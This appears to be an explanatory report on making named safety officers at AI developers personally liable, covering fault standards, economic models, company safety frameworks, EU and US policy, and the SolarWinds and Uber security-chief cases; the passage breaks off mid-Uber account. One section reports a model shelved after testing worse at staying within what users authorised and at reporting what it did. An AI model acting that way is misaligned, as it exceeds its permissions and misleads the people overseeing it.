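# Personal liability for named safety officers at AI developers

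## What it means to hold a safety officer personally liable

Personal liability for AI safety officers means that an individual, and not only a company, is legally responsible for how a developer of advanced AI handles the dangers of its models. The safety officer is whoever the developer or a statute names as responsible for assessing and limiting those dangers, whatever their job title. Personal liability covers every legal consequence for that individual, including fines, damages, a ban from the profession and a criminal sentence. Under company liability, the firm pays from its own funds. AI laws so far place almost all their penalties on companies, so most of the evidence about personal liability comes from other fields, such as banking, accounting and medicines.

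Suppose an engineer on a developer's safety team tests a new model and writes a memo warning that it gives real help to someone planning an attack. The safety officer signs the release review anyway. Months later, a user carries out such an attack with the model's help, and people die. The families can sue the company. They may also be able to sue the officer, a regulator may be able to fine her, and a prosecutor may be able to charge her, depending on what she knew, what she had the power to stop and how much fault the law requires.

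In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to get ahead of Google by a day and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. The office says chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The suit names Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. These are allegations, and the case is at an early stage. A federal judge returned it to state court in September 2026, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The attorney general has also widened a separate probe of the company to consider possible criminal charges, as Rohrer (2026) reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

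Altman is a chief executive, not a safety officer, and according to Florida, the safety staff objected. A wrongful-death suit described by Fortune (2025) similarly claims that Altman overrode safety objections, but it also sues twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. In seven complaints from April 2026, summarised by Mealey's in *Families* (2026), relatives of people killed in a school shooting in British Columbia allege that OpenAI employees had warned that a ChatGPT user posed a real-world threat and that Altman and the company took no action. A workable rule would have to distinguish the employee who gave the warning from the executive who ignored it, and the name on the review form will not always show who did which.

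### Four standards of fault

Lawmakers can set the threshold for personal liability at very different heights. The release review gives an example of each, starting with the standard that is hardest to meet and so easiest on the officer:

- Knowing falsehood or concealment: she signs a statement that the team finished its tests for help with biological weapons, knowing that it skipped half of them.
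- Gross failure in the role: engineers mark the memo urgent, and she approves the release without opening it.
- Failure to take reasonable steps, meaning the steps a competent person in the post would have taken to prevent the breach: she reads the memo, asks for a fix and never checks that anyone made it.
- Liability without fault: she does everything a competent officer would do, and she still answers for the harm because she had the authority to stop the release.

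Lawyers often plead several of these at once. Florida accuses Altman of negligence (roughly the reasonable-steps standard), gross negligence, and strict liability (liability without fault) for a defective product. It accuses only OpenAI of fraudulent misrepresentation. The labels can also mislead. Florida's consumer law sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, but a violation counts as willful if the defendant merely should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

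Some advocates of personal liability for AI executives want less than the harshest version. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that leaders should face consequences for releasing systems they know pose serious risks, ignoring or underfunding their safety teams, or hiding problems from regulators, but not for every failure. Most of his list falls under the first two standards, though underfunding a safety team looks more like a failure to take reasonable steps.

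### Sanctions, and who ends up paying them

A fine or an award of damages takes money the officer already has. She can also lose pay she was counting on, typically a bonus that the firm withholds or claws back. A professional ban cuts off future earnings and removes her from the job, which is useful in itself if she did it badly. Only individuals can be sent to prison. According to a text on Open Casebook, a site for legal teaching materials, a corporation can only pay money, whereas the threat of prison can deter an individual beyond the limit of her wealth.

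Someone other than the officer often pays the financial sanctions. An indemnity is a company's promise to pay an officer's legal costs and, where the law allows, penalties. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers individuals' legal costs and some damages. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), a review of the economics of who should pay for harm that employees cause, concludes that firms with enough capital invariably insulate their managers in one of these ways. On Kraakman's reading, a manager's liability for ordinary accidents mostly protects victims against firms that have too little money. Some laws therefore forbid companies to indemnify managers for their own misconduct. Bans and prison terms need no such rule because the officer must serve them personally.

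Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, the standard economic treatment of the question, would let employees insure themselves against liability or accept an indemnity as long as the employee's liability and the firm's together equal the harm. The parties then bear the full cost of any carelessness the insurance encourages, so they will buy it only where the relief from risk is worth more than that cost. The condition fails for a catastrophe the firm cannot pay for, the case that most worries people about advanced AI.

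Officers who face fines will also ask for higher pay, and to that extent the firm pays the fine in advance. The officers still have an incentive to prevent accidents, because they have to pay the fine if one happens.

### Why company liability may not be enough

A company cannot pay more than it has. Damages therefore give frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, no financial reason to avoid harms larger than their total resources, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic, a frontier developer, warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Shareholders lose at most what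 they invested, and *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, by Hansmann and Kraakman, notes that scholars generally accept that this limit encourages excessive risk-taking.

Personal liability is useful here as a motive for care. It does not solve the problem of compensation, because the officer has far less money than her employer. If the worst case would already ruin the company, a larger penalty gives it no further reason to take care, but the officer may still have one if her career or liberty is also at stake. Kraakman reports a related argument by the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and William Carney about fraud by senior managers. They argue that company liability does little to deter managers who act for their own benefit, especially when the firm is close to bankruptcy and the managers have little left to protect.

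Polinsky and Shavell's argument for personal liability holds even when the firm can pay for everything. They assume that a firm liable for all the harm it causes will want its staff to be careful, and ask whether it can make them careful. Employees it fires may find other jobs, and those it sues may have few assets or hide what they have. The state can usually extract more, because someone who faces jail for not paying a fine will borrow from friends and relatives to pay it.

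In their example, an employee can cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by spending $2,000 worth of effort on care. The effort is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $15,000. But after an accident, the firm can at most withhold the employee's wage of about $32,300. Carelessness raises the chance of losing that wage by three percentage points, an expected loss of about $970, so the employee saves the $2,000 and takes the risk. If the state adds a fine of $100,000, the wage rises to about $33,300 to compensate for the danger of the fine. The employee then has about $133,300 at stake, and carelessness carries an expected loss of about $4,000, which makes care the better choice. The firm's cost per unit of output also falls, from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the law deducts the employee's fine from what the firm owes.

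In the general version of the model, the employee takes the right amount of care when

*w*ₙ + *f* − *w*ₐ = *h*

where *w*ₙ is the wage if there is no accident, *w*ₐ the wage if there is one, *f* the fine and *h* the harm. The employee must stand to lose as much as everyone else does. For a large disaster that is impossible. Polinsky and Shavell mention the Bhopal chemical explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, where no employee, however senior, had assets anywhere near the damage. They also doubted that most chief executives were worth several million dollars. That has aged badly for an industry whose leaders, as Tsetis complains, stand to make billions, but set against a catastrophe the gap remains. When fines run out, what is left is prison, which Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in a study of penalties for environmental damage, treat as a possible second-best because it costs society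 more than a fine.

Applying the same model to the four standards, Polinsky and Shavell would hold the firm liable without fault and its employees only for negligence. An employee who meets the required level of care then faces no penalty, while one who falls just short faces all of it. This makes a limited penalty more effective than it would be under strict liability, where a little more care only lowers the chance of being penalized. It also means that the state can threaten prison and rarely have to impose it. This assumes that a court can tell how careful the employee was. That is a strong assumption for frontier AI, since van der Merwe and colleagues find it unclear how courts will define even the developer's duty of care.

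A safety officer also differs from the employee in this model, who causes the accident by being careless. She is a gatekeeper, someone whose job is to stop other people's wrongdoing by refusing approval or raising the alarm. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit the misconduct nor mainly profit from it but might be able to prevent it. His later review answers, in part, that this depends on how easily a wrongdoer can get around an honest gatekeeper. A company that dislikes its auditor's refusal can look for another auditor, but a chief executive may be able to simply overrule the safety officer, as Florida alleges Altman did with his safety staff. Punishing an officer in that position does not make her any more able to prevent misconduct, so liability for a named officer makes sense only if she also has real authority to block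 a release.

### The case for leaving discipline to the company

If a company pays for all the harm it causes, it already has every reason to train, supervise and sack its own staff. Polinsky and Shavell accept this, and in their model a personal fine adds nothing when the state can take no more from an employee than the firm can. Raising the company's penalty above the harm helps only if the firm sometimes escapes liability. In that case, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. If courts hold the firm liable one time in four for a $10 million harm, the penalty should be $40 million.

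Companies may also be better than courts at disciplining employees. Kraakman notes that a firm can often find the employee at fault more cheaply than an outsider can, and that when it cannot, it can still change its training or reorganise the work. He also cites the legal scholar Bruce Chapman, who argues that moving liability from the individual to the firm protects the firm from managers who would overcomply to avoid personal liability.

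Company liability alone seems sufficient for moderate harms. Florida puts OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion, and a company of that size can pay for a privacy breach and discipline whoever let it happen. Tsetis objects that company penalties are often "just another line item", but that supports larger company penalties and does not by itself justify pursuing individuals. The case for relying on company liability is much weaker for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, because the company could not pay and its power to discipline its staff would be smallest relative to the damage.

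### Diligence and disclosure, or paperwork and departures

People who expect personal liability to work predict that officers will be more diligent and disclose more. Tsetis, who co-founded a hair-supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, writes that being personally exposed made him worry about risks that were not on the safety checklist, want to hear about problems early, and be willing to delay a product even when money was at stake. An officer with the same concerns would read the engineer's memo, order more tests and take the result to the board or the regulator. This is one executive's account of himself, but it describes the same mechanism as Polinsky and Shavell's example.

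The opposite prediction starts from the possibility that courts make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell warn that employees who fear a wrongful finding of negligence may take more care than is worthwhile or avoid useful activities altogether, and that a dislike of risk makes both problems worse. Extra caution about a dangerous model might be welcome if it meant extra testing, but the worry is that people will instead turn to defensive documentation, writing or avoiding records to protect themselves rather than to reduce a danger. Kraakman's review describes a similar problem for firms, which may monitor their staff less if whatever they find can be used against them. The engineer's memo is the best evidence a prosecutor could have against the safety officer. She might respond to it with a long file of consultants' reports, or let staff know that she prefers to hear such concerns by phone. She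 might also resign or never take the job, leaving it to someone less able or less worried.

Personal liability could affect a safety officer's behaviour differently depending on what it covers. An officer liable only for concealing a warning has good reason to pass it on, but if she is liable for any harm that follows, she may wish she had never received it.

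## Who answers for safety at AI developers today

Among the large frontier developers, Anthropic comes closest to giving one safety officer written authority over whether to release a model. At the others, the chief executive or a committee decides, and the people with "safety" or "preparedness" in their titles mostly supply evidence for the decision.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

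Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure safety work has enough resources, receives reports of breaches and decides how to interpret the policy. This version of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

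Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Staff experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then receive the draft with the criticism attached and together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. If the engineer's warning from the earlier example reached a safety officer this way, she would have it when she signed and could not easily claim later that she hadn't known about it.

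Read literally, the policy gives the officer a veto, because both the chief executive and the officer must approve a Risk Report. But it has no rule for what happens when they disagree. It also doesn't say who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them or whom they report to. A chief executive who could replace the officer could easily get around a refusal. The board and the Trust have a firm check in one situation. Both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from rivals' models.

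Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took on the role around the time of the October 2024 policy update, according to the website AI Productivity. The current policy does not name the person in the role. A co-founder probably has more influence over a chief executive than a hired compliance officer would, but he also has more to gain from a successful release.

The officer's decisions have become harder for a court to judge against a fixed standard. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, separating its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following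 alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace. A judge can tell whether an officer skipped a required report, but whether she was right to find a safety argument "strong" is a matter of opinion. The yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions covers procedure, not outcomes.

Anthropic has sometimes disclosed its own lapses. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that during the first year one round of tests finished three days late and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, so it had little to lose by admitting them. But an officer who could be fined for each lapse would have had a reason to disclose fewer.

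### Advisers and committees at the other developers

OpenAI's best-known safety post is head of preparedness. That person leads the technical strategy and execution of the company's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, according to Capacity's *Sam Altman creates OpenAI's 'head of preparedness' role to tackle AI risks* (2026). OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 with a salary of $550,000, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness'* (2025). In February 2026, Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026) reported that the company had hired Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic.

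OpenAI's head of preparedness has less power than the title suggests. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and makes a recommendation to the chief executive. He or someone he designates then decides whether to release the model and accept any remaining risk, and the board can reverse that decision. On paper, the head of preparedness can warn against a release, but only the chief executive and the board can block it. It could make sense to hold such an officer liable for hiding or falsifying test results. Liability for the release itself would better fit the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom Florida chose to sue.

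Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI spread the responsibility further. Under its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind sends its plans for models that reach a danger threshold to internal governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a leadership team chooses between more testing, more safeguards and release. xAI comes closer to naming individuals. In its framework of August 2025, it said it intended to designate "risk owners", each responsible for reducing one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. That responsibility is different from having authority over the launch. A prosecutor who wanted to know who approved a dangerous model at any of these companies would probably have to work it out from minutes and messages.

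### How the EU's Code of Practice divides the job

The European Union has published a more detailed scheme, the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out steps developers can take to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the independent evaluator METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's Safety and Security chapter (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Meta declined to sign and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

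The chapter asks each signatory to allocate four responsibilities for "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. This goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to another independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It goes to the senior executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, who hand parts of it to managers below them.
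- Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking on them. At least one senior executive, for example a chief risk officer, has this task and must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance means telling the board whether the system works. A head of internal audit might do this, with help from outside auditors.

A company that follows this allocation satisfies the measure, but it can choose a different one to suit its size and structure.

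In this scheme, a typical safety officer monitors the risk, while the head of research or product owns it. A law that punished only "the safety officer" would therefore miss the executives with the most control over that risk. Not every existing post fits this division. If Kaplan is still both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, he looks more like a risk owner than an independent monitor, and Anthropic would need someone else to monitor him.

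Signatories must also give their risk teams adequate resources, independence and incentives to estimate risk correctly, and let staff challenge decisions about risk, as Kodama and Chen summarise. Personal liability would be one of those incentives, but it could distort the estimates, because someone who faces a penalty only when a model causes harm has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The Code avoids this problem because it creates duties for the company but no penalties for the people it assigns them to.

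### The White House accord

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

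The accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and oversees the fixes.

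These layers resemble the EU scheme, but they have no equivalent of ownership. Under the accord, companies promise to "empower an internal team", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but the accord does not require them to name the executive who answers for a particular danger. It sets no penalty for a company or an individual. The executives signed it themselves, but it is a promise about future controls. If they instead certified that the controls exist and work, a court could check that claim against the facts.

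Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). That describes company liability at most. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

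*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some of the promised measures were already company practice or earlier commitments. It quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord allows for some of this, since its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. If Congress did so, it could also require developers to name a responsible executive with little extra burden, because the board committee would already need someone to question.

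### Three tests of who decides

Three episodes from the autumn of 2026 give a better idea of where the power lies than the written policies do.

#### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model could handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

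Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported what it had done during a task.

Safety tests can evidently stop a flagship product at OpenAI, but it is less clear whether a safety officer can. Jain explained the decision, but these reports attribute it to the company, not to her. Under the 2025 framework, the decision would have belonged to Altman or his delegate. Jain's role also complicates naming a single officer, because OpenAI has both a head of safety systems and a head of preparedness, and an outsider could not easily tell which of them a law should name.

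OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that a developer can hold back a model without a special liability rule for safety officers. It doesn't show what happens when no senior leader faces personal legal risk, because Altman was already a defendant in several lawsuits over earlier products. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Personal liability would only partly answer that objection, because it would change what the company's decision-makers stand to lose but leave the decision with them.

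#### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

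Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the investigation's evidence. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to protect the information, even from an evaluator it works with. But the three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues will decide for themselves what is safe to say.

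Legal protections for whistleblowers might not have covered Korbak's conversations with METR. California's law protects risk staff who take certain concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors or colleagues with the power to investigate, according to Kodama and Chen. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to retaliate against people who inform the competent authorities. Neither provision names private evaluators such as METR. A safety officer who was personally liable for the accuracy of what outside evaluators learn would need to be free to talk to them without the risk of being fired for it.

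#### Anthropic delays training

In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

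Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the delay. In April, the company had added a clarification that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks it should. The chief executive announced the delay in an essay under his own name. The Responsible Scaling Officer may have played a part in it, but not publicly.

In the same essay, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the company, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of these headings concerns a named individual. By then, two of the most senior people in the industry had shown they were willing to hold back their own products, at least for a time. A law would matter more at a company whose chief executive was unwilling, and a safety officer there would need more power than any of these frameworks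 clearly gives her.

### Who has left, and why

OpenAI's head of preparedness role has changed hands quickly. The company announced the preparedness team in 2023 and reassigned its first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning less than a year later, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 and had left the role by the following spring. He said he had become an "intern" on a healthcare applications team because years in management had taken him away from writing code, the newsletter Obsolete reported. OpenAI advertised for a new head in December 2025, so the post seems to have had no permanent holder for much of that year.

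Turnover this fast would complicate a liability rule. If a model causes harm a year after its release, the person who tested it may have left the job, and the current officer may never have seen the file. The rule would have to assign responsibility for each decision to whoever held the post at the time, and the company would have to keep a record of who that was.

Other senior safety staff left OpenAI altogether, and their reasons varied:

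| Departure from OpenAI | Role | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of the team on controlling future, more capable AI | Long disagreement with the leadership over priorities, with safety behind "shiny products" |
| John Schulman, August 2024 | Co-founder who led alignment work | To focus on alignment and return to technical work |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI | More independence and freedom to publish |
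| Lilian Weng, November 2024 | Vice-president for research and safety | To try something new after almost seven years |

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team together, left in the same week. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions.

None of these people faced personal liability as a safety officer, so their departures give a very rough baseline for the prediction that such liability would drive officers away. Public statements are a poor guide to private motives, and a list like this omits people who leave quietly. A count of departures also means little without knowing how many people held comparable jobs and how often senior researchers leave AI companies in general. But anyone who cites resignations after a new law as evidence for the prediction would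 have to show that they exceeded the turnover before it.

Why these people left their roles matters as much as how many did. Leike left because he could not get the company to change its priorities, and liability without more authority would give someone in his position another reason to go. A law that also gave the officer power to block a release might have persuaded him to stay. It would probably have made less difference to Candela or Schulman, who said they wanted to do technical work.

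Several of those who left one developer's safety team joined another's. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, and Scandinaro later moved the other way. In each case the employer lost an experienced person who stayed in the field. An industry-wide liability rule would also apply at the next company, so an officer could escape it only by giving up this kind of work.

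## Security chiefs in court: SolarWinds and Uber

The existing job most like an AI safety officer's is probably chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who protects a company's computer systems and data. A CISO looks for dangers in technology that other people built, often depends on those people to fix them, and has a say in what the company tells customers and regulators. In two closely watched cases, US authorities took security chiefs to court over how they did this job. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Timothy Brown of the software company SolarWinds and dropped the case two years later. Federal prosecutors charged Joseph Sullivan of the ride-hailing company Uber, and a jury convicted him.

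### The case against SolarWinds and Brown

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to its main product, Orion. The code could give them access to the systems of customers who installed the update. *SolarWinds Dismissed*, by Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, puts the number of customers potentially exposed in the thousands and notes the wide agreement that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service was responsible. SolarWinds told investors about the attack on 14 December. Its share price fell by about 25% over the next two days and by about 35% by the end of the month.

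The SEC mainly polices what companies tell investors, so it needed more than bad security to bring a case. On 30 October 2023, the SEC (2023) accused SolarWinds and Brown of defrauding investors for more than two years, from the company's stock market debut in October 2018 until it announced the attack. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, the SEC had never before brought a cybersecurity case against an individual CISO. JD Supra's *The SEC Charges SolarWinds* reports that the SEC had also formally notified the company's finance chief that it intended to charge him. It ultimately sued only SolarWinds and Brown.

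The most important public document in the case was a "Security Statement" on the SolarWinds website. It described the company's password rules, its limits on who could reach which systems, its methods for writing secure software and its use of a standard security framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The SEC set the company's public claims against what its staff had written internally:

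- In 2018 an engineer's presentation, which Brown received, called the set-up for remote access "not very secure" and warned that an intruder could do more or less anything without the company noticing in time.
- Brown's own presentations said in 2018 that the company's critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state" and in 2019 that access to critical systems was "inappropriate".
- In June 2020, while looking into an attack on a customer, Brown wrote that the attacker might want to use Orion in larger attacks, which was "very concerning" because "our backends are not that resilient".
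- In September 2020 a document shared with Brown and others said that the company was finding security problems faster than its engineers could fix them.

Based on this material, the SEC accused SolarWinds and Brown of fraud over the Security Statement and over rosy remarks in press releases, blog posts and podcasts. Public companies must also describe the main risks to their business in their filings. The SEC said SolarWinds had described cyberattacks in generic and hypothetical terms while the company and Brown knew of specific weaknesses. It also claimed that the December 2020 filing gave an incomplete account of the attack.

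The remaining claims concerned SolarWinds' internal procedures, known as controls. US law requires public companies to keep adequate internal accounting controls, and the SEC argued that SolarWinds broke this rule by failing to protect its most valuable assets, including Orion. The SEC had never before based such a claim on technical security failings. It also alleged that SolarWinds lacked proper procedures for reporting security incidents to management. The SEC accused Brown of aiding and abetting the company's violations and asked the court for civil penalties, repayment of any gains and an order barring him from serving as an officer or director.

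Most of this falls under knowing falsehood or concealment, near the top of the range of fault described earlier. But the SEC also alleged that Brown had failed to fix problems he knew about and had sometimes not pressed them hard enough inside the company, which is closer to a failure to take reasonable steps. If that alone were enough for liability, a security chief might be held liable after asking for the engineering budget to fix a problem and being refused.

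### What the judge dismissed

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case in a 107-page opinion, which Tannenbaum and colleagues summarise. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

Engelmayer rejected the claims about the press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered them "corporate puffery", general boasting too vague to count as a false statement. He also rejected the claims about the December 2020 filing because the SEC was relying on hindsight. SolarWinds wrote that filing while it was still investigating, and he judged it by what a company could say at that point. He rejected the claim about hypothetical risks because SolarWinds had told investors that its systems were "vulnerable"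 to attackers working for foreign governments.

The judge dismissed the SEC's accounting-controls claim because those controls exist to ensure the integrity of a company's financial transactions. A weak password on a source-code server may be dangerous without making the accounts wrong. If the SEC had won this point, it could have treated poor protection of almost any asset as a breach of securities law, with the security chief as an accomplice. At an AI developer, the most obvious such asset would have been its model weights, the files of numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy.

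The claim about reporting procedures rested on two incidents that SolarWinds had misclassified. Engelmayer found that two mistakes did not amount to "systemic deficiencies". The distinction between isolated mistakes and systemic ones is useful for any rule on safety officers, since even a good system for ranking warnings will sometimes rank one too low.

The surviving claim was that the Security Statement misdescribed SolarWinds's passwords and access controls. The statement described specific practices, and the SEC had alleged facts that, if true, showed a large gap between those descriptions and the company's actual practices. Although the statement was on the company's website and not in a securities filing, it was part of the "total mix of information" available to investors because anyone could read it.

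### Why the case ended

The surviving claim grew weaker after the two sides exchanged evidence. In April 2025, SolarWinds and Brown asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. In a joint statement of undisputed facts, the SEC accepted that the company had used the NIST framework, enforced complex passwords, given employees access according to their roles and tested its software for security flaws, as described in the Security Statement.

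The SEC's quotations from internal documents were damaging, but a list of failures, even an accurate one, is weak evidence that a practice did not exist. A company can have a rule that staff get only the access they need, apply it every day and still find people with access they should not have. Someone whose job is to find those exceptions will write presentations full of them.

In July 2025 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, but they never finalised the settlement. On 20 November they agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means the SEC cannot sue again over the same conduct. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the only condition was that SolarWinds and Brown gave up any claims against the government arising from the case. These included claims for legal fees, so whoever paid Brown's lawyers could not recover the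 money from the SEC.

The SEC gave almost no explanation for dismissing the case. Its short notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement does not address what had changed since the summer.

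Weak evidence and politics are both likely reasons the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case. Tannenbaum and colleagues link the decision to a new administration that wanted the SEC to focus on plainer kinds of fraud. *SEC Dismisses SolarWinds Lawsuit*, by Reynolds, Ravi and colleagues, notes that current commissioners had already criticised using accounting-control rules against every perceived disclosure failure. In 2024, dissenting commissioners accused the agency of playing "Monday morning quarterback" in related cases and wanted it to treat hacked companies as victims.

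The case is therefore a weak precedent. It never went to trial or appeal, and other federal judges need not follow Engelmayer's ruling. Tannenbaum and colleagues think a court could have reached the opposite result if it had seen one or two statements slightly differently. A future SEC could bring a similar case against another security chief, and would do best to start from a specific public claim and evidence that it was untrue.

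The SEC's notice still described Brown as the company's CISO, so he had kept his job despite the lawsuit. But he had faced an accusation of fraud and a possible ban for just over two years. People can fear a rule that often leads to lawsuits, even if it rarely leads to penalties.

### The breach at Uber

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code publicly visible on GitHub, a site where developers store and share their work, and used it to download data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began to investigate Uber's data security and what the company had said about it. In 2015 Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had worked in a computer hacking unit, as chief security officer.

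Sullivan then became closely involved in Uber's response to the FTC, according to Judge McKeown's opinion for the appeal court in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025). He gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's security, testified about matters including encryption, and supervised at least two of the company's official statements.

In October 2016 hackers broke in again in nearly the same way. They got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same kind of key and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, they also took the personal details of 57 million customers. The downloaded data was unencrypted.

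Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the theft. Sullivan and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which Sullivan helped to draft. It presented the theft as research and omitted that the hackers had downloaded any data. Uber used its existing "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders for finding and reporting security flaws, as cover to pay the hackers $100,000, and they agreed to delete the data.

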